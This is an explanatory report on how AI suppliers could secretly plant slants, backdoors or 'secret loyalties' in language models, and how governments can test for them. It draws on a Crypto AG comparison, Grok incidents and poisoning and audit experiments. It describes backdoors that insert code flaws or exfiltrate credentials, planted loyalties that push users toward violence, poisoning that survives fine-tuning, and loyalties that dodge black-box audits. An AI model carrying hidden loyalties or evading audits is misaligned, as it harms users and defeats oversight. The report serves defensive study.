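# Covert manipulation of AI models by their suppliers, and how governments can test for it

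## What a government relies on when it uses a foreign AI model

Covert manipulation of an AI model occurs when its supplier deliberately and secretly shapes the model's behaviour to serve the supplier, or a government with power over the supplier, at the expense of the model's users. The concern is mainly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which produce text in response to text. Officials use them to summarise documents, draft briefings, translate and write software. Few countries have companies that train leading models, so most governments that want one must get it from abroad and decide how far to trust a product whose inner workings nobody, including its maker, fully understands.

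### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a string of numbers, combines these with billions of other numbers called weights, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers start with random weights and adjust them in stages, rather than writing them by hand.

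In the first stage, bulk training, a computer feeds the function passages from a huge collection of web pages, books and code, compares the predicted next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real word more likely. After trillions of words, the function can continue almost any text fluently. Training has also stored many facts and opinions in its weights, because both help with prediction. The function is still a poor assistant, because it is as likely to follow a question with more questions as with an answer.

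In post-training, developers turn the model into a product by adjusting its weights further, using sample answers, ratings of the model's own answers, and tasks whose results a computer can check. This stage largely determines what the model refuses to do and how it handles political questions. It also matters more than it used to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

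The last component is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text, such as "answer in French and cite the relevant statute". Whoever runs the model can rewrite it in a minute without changing the weights, and users do not normally see it.

A supplier can intervene at any of these stages, but only the system prompt is in plain language. An inspector who suspects that an ordinary program treats one country's users differently can look for the line of code that checks the user's country, but a model has no such line. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that a model acquires its behaviour from patterns in its training data rather than from explicit instructions, so tampering with the data can leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system. Any one behaviour is typically spread across a vast number of weights that also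 contribute to unrelated behaviour.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's weights are doing, and two of the field's leading teams have adopted less ambitious goals. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) described how Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards narrower practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained that fully understanding a model's mechanisms was no longer the main focus of Anthropic's team. Both teams study their own employers' models, with complete access and easy contact with the people who trained them. A government inspecting a foreign model would usually have much less access and less help from its developers.

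### Three ways of receiving a model

How much a government has to take on trust depends heavily on whose machines do the computing.

| Who runs the model | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can change | What the supplier can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Every request, attached document and answer | Weights, system prompt and filters, at any time | The whole service |
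| A third party, such as a cloud company | Nothing by default if the weights are public; otherwise it depends on the contract | New versions that the third party agrees to install | Later versions and, for a private model, the licence |
| The government itself | Nothing, if the machines are cut off from outside networks | Nothing after the download | Later versions only |

A hosted model runs on the supplier's machines. A contract can forbid the supplier to keep or study what customers send, but the machines still have to process the text in readable form, so only legal and organisational measures protect it. The supplier can also give one customer a different version of the model from everyone else's, or change it overnight, and the customer may have no way of noticing.

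A third party can host either an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, or a private model that its developer licenses to a cloud company. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a congressional investigation, reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on the infrastructure of service providers in the United States. Alibaba need not receive any customer messages under this arrangement. The service provider can read the traffic and stop the service, as Alibaba could if it hosted the models itself. With a private model, the developer usually continues to provide the updates, and what it can see depends on an agreement between the two companies that the government may never have read.

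Downloading a model gives a government the most control, since the supplier can no longer watch, alter or disable the copy. But a model with permission to send email or open web pages can still leak information on its own unless someone controls its network connection. The copy also contains whatever the supplier put into the weights before release. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned Congress before the current generation of models existed that there was no good way to tell whether a downloaded model contained hidden behaviour, and that such behaviour could survive when the new owner adapted the model to another task.

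A government may also be running a foreign model without knowing it. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party pointed out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

### Slant, triggers and backdoors

The simplest manipulation a supplier could build into a model is a slant, a constant bias in its answers. For example, a model might describe a border dispute in the vocabulary of the supplier's foreign ministry no matter who asks. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the least worrying kind of manipulation because it is fairly easy to find with ordinary evaluation. They are probably right about crude cases, but less obviously right about a slant that shows only in what the model leaves out.

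A backdoor is hidden behaviour built into a model's weights that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be an input or a circumstance, such as the name of a particular ministry in a document. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that writes sound software for most customers and introduces exploitable bugs only when the surrounding files contain signs of an American federal contractor. It does this rarely enough that the bugs look like ordinary mistakes. Tests on other files would not reveal the behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a more advanced possibility, called a secret loyalty, in which a model pursues a particular actor's interests across many situations without needing a trigger.

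Tests for covert manipulation are either black-box or white-box. A black-box test uses only inputs and outputs. For example, an inspector might ask a model the same two hundred questions about a disputed island in English and in Chinese and compare the answers. A white-box test also examines the weights and the model's internal activity. The inspector might record which internal values change when a ministry's name appears in a document, and check whether an equally obscure name has the same effect. Anyone who can send requests to the model can run a black-box test, but a white-box test requires either the weights or a supplier willing to run the measurements. For a hosted model, that means relying on the party under inspection. Lindsey expects black-box methods to catch less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make this difference in access more important.

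### Crypto AG

For decades, governments bought rigged equipment from a foreign supplier they trusted. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. These devices scramble a message so that only a recipient with the right settings can read it. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the American CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned half of the company each from 12 June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from 30 June 1994. The fullest public account is a 2020 Washington Post investigation based on a classified CIA history, syndicated in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. By that account, the operation ran until 2018, when the CIA sold off the company's assets. It grew out of a 1951 agreement by the founder, Boris Hagelin, to sell his best machines only to countries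 that the US government approved.

The rigging was in the mathematics. An electronic cipher machine can produce a long stream of seemingly random characters and mix it with the message, which stays secret only if nobody can predict the stream. Peter Jenks, an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, realised that a circuit could be designed to produce a stream that looked random but repeated itself often enough for the agency's computers to exploit. In 1967 Crypto launched the H-460, and the NSA had designed all of its inner workings. The machines did not reveal their keys, and the agency still had to intercept the messages, but the weakness sometimes cut months of code-breaking to seconds. Friendly governments got a secure version. At times in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded had passed through Crypto's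 equipment.

The two services later adopted written principles for the rigged designs. A weakness had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if found, easy to pass off as a technical or human error.

Suspicion still arose, far more often from people than from tests. In 1977 Crypto dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after the Americans could suddenly no longer read Syrian traffic. He had apparently repaired Syria's machines on his own initiative. Mengia Caflisch, an engineer hired in 1978, and her colleague Juerg Spoerndli concluded that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of scrambled text with the original. Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War in 1982, so Crypto sent a mathematician who knew the machines were rigged. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. In 1986 President Reagan described intercepted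 Libyan messages in such detail that Iran, another customer, began to worry. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the rigging. His public complaints after his release led at least half a dozen countries to cancel or suspend contracts, though Iran resumed its purchases almost at once.

Even a capable state can inspect a suspect machine, with an insider's account of what to look for, and still be unable to tell whether it was tampered with. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, describes such a case. In 1977 Crypto's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that the company belonged to German and American intelligence and was deliberately weakening machines for export. The army's signals office recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, but it took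 until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring country. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove the allegation nor rule it out, although the circuit did not quite match the description in the user's manual.

The police investigated again in 1994, questioning Buehler and 20 other people connected with the company, but closed their inquiry the following year without establishing who owned it. Swiss foreign intelligence had known who the owners were since the autumn of 1993 and had kept this from ministers. However, every check of the Crypto machines Switzerland itself used found them secure. GPDel said this was partly because the government could examine the machines and even influence their design, which it considered possible only with a supplier that develops and manufactures inside the country.

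### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Crypto AG case shows that intelligence services will put great effort into corrupting a product that other governments depend on. It is not evidence against any particular AI company, and the technical similarity between cipher machines and AI models is weaker than it first appears.

A cipher machine does one job, and there is an exact standard for doing it well. Caflisch and Spoerndli could measure the weakness they found, and the signals office could compare the circuit with the manual. No manual specifies how a language model should answer a question about trade policy, and a poor answer might reflect manipulation, a gap in the training data or simple error. The principle of making every weakness look like a mistake would therefore be much easier to follow with a model than it was with a circuit.

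Open-weight models are also distributed differently. Crypto shipped one machine to its friends and another to its targets, and a customer had little chance to compare them. The publisher of an open-weight model normally gives everyone the same file, so any instruction to treat one country worse has to be somewhere in that file, where researchers anywhere can look for it. The supplier of a hosted model, like Crypto, can give customers different versions, since it can choose which one to run for each request.

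The likely harm from an AI model is also different. Crypto AG's machines harmed their users only by exposing their secrets. A supplier that hosts a model can read its customers' text without weakening anything, because they send it in readable form. If a government instead runs a downloaded model on its own isolated computers, the model cannot pass secrets to anyone, but a manipulated model can still produce an assessment that plays down a threat or software with a security hole.

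Finding a backdoor in a supplier's model would not by itself show that the supplier had put it there. The weakness in the H-460 was deliberate, but models pick up leanings from their training data that nobody intended, and outsiders can plant things in that data. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later went into the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The text allowed users to get around the model's safety restrictions.

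### How far the dependence goes

According to Smalley's (2026) summary of the House investigation, in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Chinese models have spread through American business mostly because they are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work. Airbnb's assistant, built on Qwen, handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. This kind of dependence leaves no billing records, and the House Homeland Security Committee conceded that much of the use is hard to track. Its chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, two competing Chinese makers of network equipment. American carriers kept buying their equipment for years after an official warning, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion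 programme to remove it.

For most other countries, the foreign supplier is more likely to be American. US companies dominate the development of the most advanced models, and Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week, including more than half the population in some countries. Governments are adopting AI too. In a survey that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 64 percent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Those employees can largely choose suppliers that operate under US law. A European ministry whose staff used hosted American models as often would send much of its daily paperwork to companies that answer to another government.

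## What a supplier can hide in a model

A supplier could hide a slant, a backdoor or a secret loyalty in a model. A European ministry that uses an American model and an American company that builds on a Chinese one both face these three kinds of manipulation. Slants appear in ordinary models even when nobody intends them, and researchers have planted many backdoors in test models, but a secret loyalty in the fullest sense is still hypothetical.

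### Comparing the three kinds

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) places hidden behaviour on two scales. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the behaviour appears. It can be as narrow as one particular password or signal, or so wide that the model checks every conversation for an opportunity to act. Action breadth is the freedom the model has once the behaviour is active. The model may be limited to one fixed act, such as inserting a specific flaw into software, or it may work out for itself what would help most.

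| Kind | Government example | When it is active | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant | Intelligence summaries that consistently underrate a rival's forces | Wide: whenever the subject comes up | Narrow: it tilts wording and the choice of facts |
| Backdoor | A military drone that fails to engage vehicles with a certain marking | Narrow: only when the marking is in view | Narrow: one fixed failure |
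| Secret loyalty | An office assistant that looks through a trade ministry's files and email for chances to help the supplier's government | Wide: during any task | Wide: it might drop a paragraph, delay a message or recommend a weaker clause |

All three examples are hypothetical; Banerjee and Aarne suggested the intelligence summaries and the drone. The scales also allow a combination that is not in the table. A model could behave normally until a code phrase appeared in a document, and from then on serve the supplier's government by whatever means seemed best. This would be hard for an inspector to detect, because they would not know the phrase or what specific behavior to look for.

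Kwon and colleagues define a "secret loyalty" as any undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. By that definition, a backdoor that serves a foreign state is a narrow secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne worry mainly about broad ones. The distinction matters when reading claims about what researchers have achieved, because they have so far built only narrow loyalties.

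Triggers can be more complex than a single phrase. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as code that looks American and the name of a particular agency. The developer's own tests would be unlikely to meet both. If one test document in a thousand met each condition, independently of the other, an inspector would need about a million documents to expect a single activation. The trigger could also be the user's identity, and outsiders have already tested Chinese coding models for this.

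### How little data a backdoor needs

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published in 2024. They trained models to put security holes into code when a trigger was present. The models kept doing so even after safety training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The result showed that ordinary safety training cannot be relied on to remove planted behaviour. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, in a later stage of training, so the experiment did not show how much someone could do with only a few documents on the public web.

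In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as models and their training data grow. They trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which for a large model would be an implausible amount of text.

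The team measured success by perplexity, which is how improbable each successive word fragment in the output was. A rise of more than 50 when the phrase was present meant that the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text, and that model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

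Follow-up experiments with other behaviours showed the same pattern. In one, the team trained an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In another, they used post-training to make a model comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the model scored about as well on standard tests as one without the backdoor, so a buyer who checked only those scores would have had no reason to suspect it.

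The experiment stopped at models with 13 billion weights, so Banerjee and Aarne go beyond it when they take it to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and earlier work had found it harder to teach one to write flawed code. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the backdoor that made a model switch to German, and the team did not test whether any of its backdoors would survive full post-training.

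### Why a supplier has the easier task

An outsider who plants poisoned text on the web succeeds only if the developer collects the right pages, the filters let them through, the text has the intended effect, and the effect survives training that the outsider cannot see. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray". Anthropic made a similar point in defence of publishing its results, arguing that attackers lacked ways to get their text into a training set, rather than knowledge of how many documents they needed. It also argued that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has acted.

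None of this helps against a dishonest supplier. In Anthropic's argument the developer is defending the model, but here the developer is the attacker. The supplier chooses the data and runs the filters, and the customer sees only the finished model. The supplier can work in the post-training stage, where most of the data is private and where, Banerjee and Aarne suspect, companies check less carefully. It can test the hidden behaviour and try again until the behaviour is reliable. It can also add the behaviour last, so that none of its own later training weakens it.

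The figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to what a supplier could do, because a company that wanted to plant a backdoor could use 250,000. It would have more difficulty making the behaviour precise enough not to show up by accident, and keeping the people involved quiet. Crypto AG handled the mathematics well for decades, and its trouble came mostly from engineers who noticed something odd. Staff at a model developer also prepare data, read logs and run tests, and any of them might notice a backdoor.

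It is uncertain how many people at a supplier would have to know about the manipulation. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access, while junior engineers work directly on the data and the weights. Either might act alone or for an intelligence service that had recruited them. A government could therefore receive a manipulated model from a company whose leaders knew nothing about it. This would be just as harmful, but the remedy would differ because an innocent supplier would have good reason to help find the fault.

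### Whether a backdoor survives the customer's training

Companies that download a model often train it further for their own purposes. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this would remove a supplier's backdoor. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. They first planted a backdoor, as a supplier could, that made the model send a file of passwords and access keys to an outsider whenever it came across a certain comment in the code. They then trained the model as a customer unaware of the backdoor might, first on thousands of records of successful software repairs and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts repairs and the training software rewards good ones.

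They also tried a version in which the supplier had not seen the customer's data but had prepared the backdoor to withstand later training. The table shows how often the model tried to send the file in 100 triggered test cases.

| Model size | Before the customer's training | After it, ordinary backdoor | After it, prepared backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 76% |
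| 30 billion | 100% | 8% | 36% |

Almost all of the decline came from the repair records. Reinforcement learning left the remaining behaviour roughly unchanged, though in one variant of the test it doubled the 30-billion-parameter model's rate from 6 to 12 percent. With only 100 cases, the increase could be partly luck. Still, the reward depended on fixing bugs and did not penalise theft, which never came up during training. In 100 matching cases without the comment, none of the models misbehaved after reinforcement learning.

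Even a rate of 7 percent could be enough for an attacker who can put the comment in many files. But the tampering also made the 30-billion model much worse at coding, which should reassure buyers somewhat, since no sensible buyer would choose a coding model that had lost four-fifths of its ability. The model solved 33.7 percent of a standard set of 300 software problems before the tampering, 6.7 percent with the ordinary backdoor, and 5.3 percent with the prepared one. The customer's training did not repair the damage. The 7-billion model, which gave the most alarming figures, solved none of the problems even before the tampering, so this test could not have revealed any damage to it.

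A real supplier would probably hide the behaviour more carefully, since it could mix it into the model's normal training rather than add it to a finished model. Zhan and colleagues did not show that this works. The customer training in their experiment was also light by commercial standards. Cursor, which makes a widely used coding tool, built its Composer 2 model by putting the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 through additional bulk training and large-scale reinforcement learning. Training on that scale might remove more of a backdoor than the experiment did, but it would be unwise to count on it, because when Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model more of the same repair training, the backdoor weakened further but remained.

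### Instructions outside the weights

A supplier that hosts a model can manipulate its answers without any training, by rewriting the system prompt, filtering the answers or controlling which sources the model's search tool returns. A customer who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves avoids all three. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, DeepSeek, Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not disclose the system prompts on their own hosted services.

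The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers questions on Musk's social network X. In February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), users reading Grok's system prompt, which xAI had left public, found an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line had affected Grok's answers and said that an employee had added it without asking anyone.

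Three months later, Grok began answering questions about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about. According to an Associated Press story in Arab News (2025), xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, had tested Grok with a photograph from a dog show and received the same material. Chatbots normally vary their answers, but Grok kept making almost identical points, so she concluded that someone had written them in. She thought the person had also made a mistake that caused the answer to appear far more often than intended.

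If she was right, the public noticed because the work was clumsy. An instruction that took effect only when users asked about South Africa would have looked like ordinary slant, and few people would have thought to compare answers.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to review every change and to monitor the answers around the clock. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". As reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the underlying model. But Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, found that part of the text xAI blamed was missing from the history of prompts it had published. The company updated that record by hand. A published prompt is useful evidence of what a supplier says it runs, but it does not prove what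 is running.

### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

A few days after the antisemitic posts, xAI released Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The reasoning Grok displayed showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, and included the comment that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then answered "Israel".

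Grok readily repeated its system prompt, the obvious place to look for an explanation, but the prompt did not mention Musk's opinions and called for sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok had connected the facts that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so searched for his views to use as its own. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides' arguments. In The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, the software architect Tim Kellogg contrasted the behaviour with earlier prompt changes and said it seemed "baked into the core of Grok".

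On 15 July xAI gave much the same account as Willison. The company said that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". To fix this, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

Kwon and colleagues cite what is evidently this case as a sign that the threat is real, and describe the model as systematically consulting one person's views. "Systematically" is a little strong. Willison knew of three examples, including his own, and of a fourth in which Grok looked for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". More importantly, nobody has shown that xAI intended the behaviour, and without intent it is not a secret loyalty by Kwon and colleagues' own definition. The case does establish that a leading model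 can defer to its owner without being told to, and that the weights and the prompt can produce such behaviour together. The prompt told the model who had built it, and training supplied the tendency to defer. If a customer had run the same weights with a different prompt, the behaviour might have disappeared, or it might have persisted because the new prompt lacked xAI's correction.

Outsiders again had an easy clue, because the search appeared on the screen. If the model had learned its owner's opinions during training, it would not have needed to search for them, and outsiders would not have had that clue.

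### From test models to the best models

These experiments all planted behaviours in fairly small models. Souly and colleagues used models of up to 13 billion weights, and Zhan and colleagues used models of up to 30 billion. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted narrow loyalties in models of up to 32 billion. The leading commercial models are much larger and go through far more post-training, so the results may not carry over to them. The available evidence on the effect of size is mixed.

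Some evidence suggests that large models are easier to corrupt. Souly and colleagues did not need more documents to corrupt larger models, and they report that backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were more likely to persist in larger models. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour more quickly from a small amount of poisoned data. But the results of Zhan and colleagues show no such trend. After the customer's training, the ordinary backdoor was about equally weak in the 3-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter models, and strongest in the model between them in size.

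Much of this uncertainty matters little to a supplier whose customer, such as a ministry, uses the model as delivered. Whether a backdoor survives further training matters mainly to outsiders who poison someone else's training data and to suppliers whose customers retrain the model. There is no doubt that a supplier can train a backdoor into a model of any size. Post-training already teaches the best models to behave differently in different circumstances, for instance to answer in the user's language or to refuse certain requests. A backdoor is the same kind of conditional behaviour, with a condition that the supplier has not disclosed.

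It is much less clear whether a supplier could do this in a leading model without side effects that its own staff, its customers or independent researchers would notice. Those side effects can be large, as they were in the damaged 30-billion-parameter model. The published experiments on small models cannot settle the question, and a company that had succeeded would not publish its results.

### Loyalty without a trigger

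A broad secret loyalty requires much more of the model. In situations its trainers never described, it has to recognise what would benefit the party it secretly serves, judge whether acting is safe and choose a suitable action, while otherwise behaving normally. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness of their circumstances, the intelligence and the agency for this, though they expected that to change soon. Models have since become much better at long tasks without supervision, so that objection is now weaker.

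Leading models already contain the knowledge needed to serve a particular government, including roughly what it wants and how a loyal official would act. A supplier would have to train in a lasting tendency to act on that knowledge, and there is little evidence that this can be done. An attacker can demonstrate a link between a phrase and an action in a few hundred training examples, but no set of examples covers every way to be useful to a foreign government. The model might learn something cruder than its trainers intended, such as a general bias in favour of the country, which a test for slant could detect. Kwon and colleagues treat it as an open question whether anyone can produce such a broad loyalty with current methods.

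The most serious case is a model that pursues a hidden goal all the time, without needing a password to trigger it. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, writes in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* that such a model could tamper with the development of later models so that they share its loyalty. Davidson believes these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

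A government buying an office assistant has reason to worry well before that point. A model could do most of the damage in the trade ministry example without brilliant scheming. When it sorted bids, summarised objections and drafted replies, it would only need to favour one side modestly and fairly consistently, in small choices that officials had no reason to check. Such a preference falls between a slant in political answers and a full secret loyalty, and a supplier could attempt it without a breakthrough in AI research.

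## Arranging the inspection and the access it needs

Before testing a model, a government has to decide who will inspect it, where they will work and what the supplier must let them see. Access matters most, because it limits which tests even a skilled inspector can run. If the model is open-weight, the government needs the supplier's agreement only for what the supplier has kept back, usually the training data, earlier versions of the model and access to the people who built it. If the model is hosted, the government has to negotiate for everything beyond the ordinary service.

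### Levels of access

| Access | What an inspector can test | What the supplier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether answers lean, and whether they change with the subject, the language or the user | Little, since every customer has this access |
| Queries with visible reasoning | Also whether the steps a model writes down before answering reveal anything odd, such as Grok's searches for Musk's opinions | Competitors could train their own models on the reasoning |
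| Weights | Also what happens inside the model, and how it behaves after further training | A leak would give away the product |
| Weights with earlier checkpoints | Also what changed between one stage of training and the next | A leak would reveal how the company trains, and early versions may lack safety training |
| Training data and staff | Also whether the data contain planted examples, and who approved them | Exposure of trade secrets, and lawsuits over copyrighted text |

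A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saved partway through training. An inspector who has the checkpoint from just before post-training can compare it with the finished model and concentrate on the differences.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the main argument against relying on queries. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so inspectors have to guess which ones matter, and no finite number of queries can guarantee how the model will behave on the rest. Queries have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations often don't match how it reached its answers.

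Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of access to the weights with the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. An inspector who can only query the model has to look for flattery in its answers. Access to the weights lets the inspector also check whether the model's internal activity contains any trace of the user's politics. If there is none, the model is unlikely to be acting on the user's politics. A government could run the same check for a user's nationality, but it would probably learn less. A capable model infers nationality for harmless reasons, such as choosing the right spelling or currency, so the trace will nearly always be there.

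*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries as the minimum that any informative audit needs. Queries give concrete evidence about the system, work on any type of model and carry less risk for the supplier than deeper access. The paper also holds that query results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is reasonable to assume of an honest supplier, but it fails if the supplier can recognise the inspector's account and answer it with a different model. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since neither proposes to do without queries, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an auditor needs more. A search for behaviour that the supplier may have deliberately hidden is a strong candidate for deeper access.

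### What auditors found with different access

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran a game in which one side trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and auditors with different levels of access tried to discover it. According to an article by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman on testing the AI that governments use, auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and the training data, and the team that could only query the model failed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* notes of the same game that methods that examine a model's internal activity can recover such objectives, while simply asking the model never worked under realistic conditions.

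The result supports asking for more than queries, but it is weak evidence. Only one team had to work with queries alone. The successful auditors had both the weights and the data, so the comparison cannot show which of the two a government should insist on if it can get only one. The auditors also knew there was something to find, and a government inspector would not know that.

Lamerton and Roger studied how much an auditor can find by querying a model when the auditor has a good idea of what to look for. They trained Qwen models of three sizes, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to serve a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user towards violence, sabotage or terrorism. Otherwise they behaved as ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations designed to activate it,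 and in at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations that lacked the activating condition.

The researchers then tried five techniques for exposing the loyalty:

- asking the model about it directly
- writing the first words of an answer for the model to continue
- doing the same with a private planning note
- having the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format
- letting the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

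They made 30 attempts with each technique on each model, and repeated this for auditors with different levels of knowledge. They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model.

| What the auditor knew | Attempts that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | None |
| Models can have secret loyalties | None |
| What activates this loyalty, but not whom it serves | None |
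| Whom it serves, but not what activates it | 0 to 17%, depending on the model and technique |
| Both | 40 to 50%, using Petri |

Knowing whom the model served helped the auditors in the experiment more than knowing what activated its loyalty. This is encouraging for governments, because they usually have an obvious suspect: the supplier's own government. But they would still know less than the auditors, who had the name of one politician and knew it was correct. A real inspector would have a list of suspects that might include a head of state, a ruling party, an army and the company itself.

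The low figures for auditors who knew the politician are success rates per attempt, so an auditor who tries repeatedly could have a much better chance of exposing a loyalty. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, independently of the others, 30 attempts have about a 96 percent chance of at least one success. These five techniques produced no false alarms on the original Qwen models, so even one confirmed success would have been significant. But the researchers knew exactly what they had planted when they confirmed each success by hand.

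The loyalty was harder to find when less of the training data taught it. The researchers also trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model in which conversations teaching the loyalty made up at most 12.5 percent of the data. No technique succeeded more than once in 30 attempts on these versions, even when the auditor knew which politician the model was loyal to.

False alarms became a problem when the auditor knew everything. The smallest original model, which had no planted loyalty, gave answers that looked loyal in 70 percent of Petri's conversations, more than any of the three loyal models. An inspector who asks leading questions about extreme politics will get some alarming answers even from a model with no planted loyalty, and so needs to test a comparable model as well as the one under inspection. Repeating the test with other politicians' names also helps. When Lamerton and Roger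 did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, its real loyalty stood out on three of Petri's four measures.

They suggest that an inspector could search for a loyalty by testing every combination of possible beneficiary and activating condition, but expect even a moderately broad search to cost too much. Each combination might take 20 conversations, so testing 50 beneficiaries and 200 conditions would take 200,000. A national agency could probably afford that, but would have more trouble making sure that the 200 conditions included the right one.

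### Looking for the loyalty in the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each dataset and rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5 percent of the data taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were ones the researchers had planted. When that share was halved, three of the five top-rated conversations were planted, and when it was halved again, one of three was.

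They conclude that monitoring can find planted examples even when they are a small share of the data. Their evidence at these low shares comes from nine planted conversations. The monitor also gave its top rating to two innocent conversations in each sample, or roughly 2 percent of them. At that rate, a million innocent conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. If the set contained only 250 poisoned examples, the number that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoors, investigators would have to check about 80 false alarms for each poisoned example, even if the monitor found them all.

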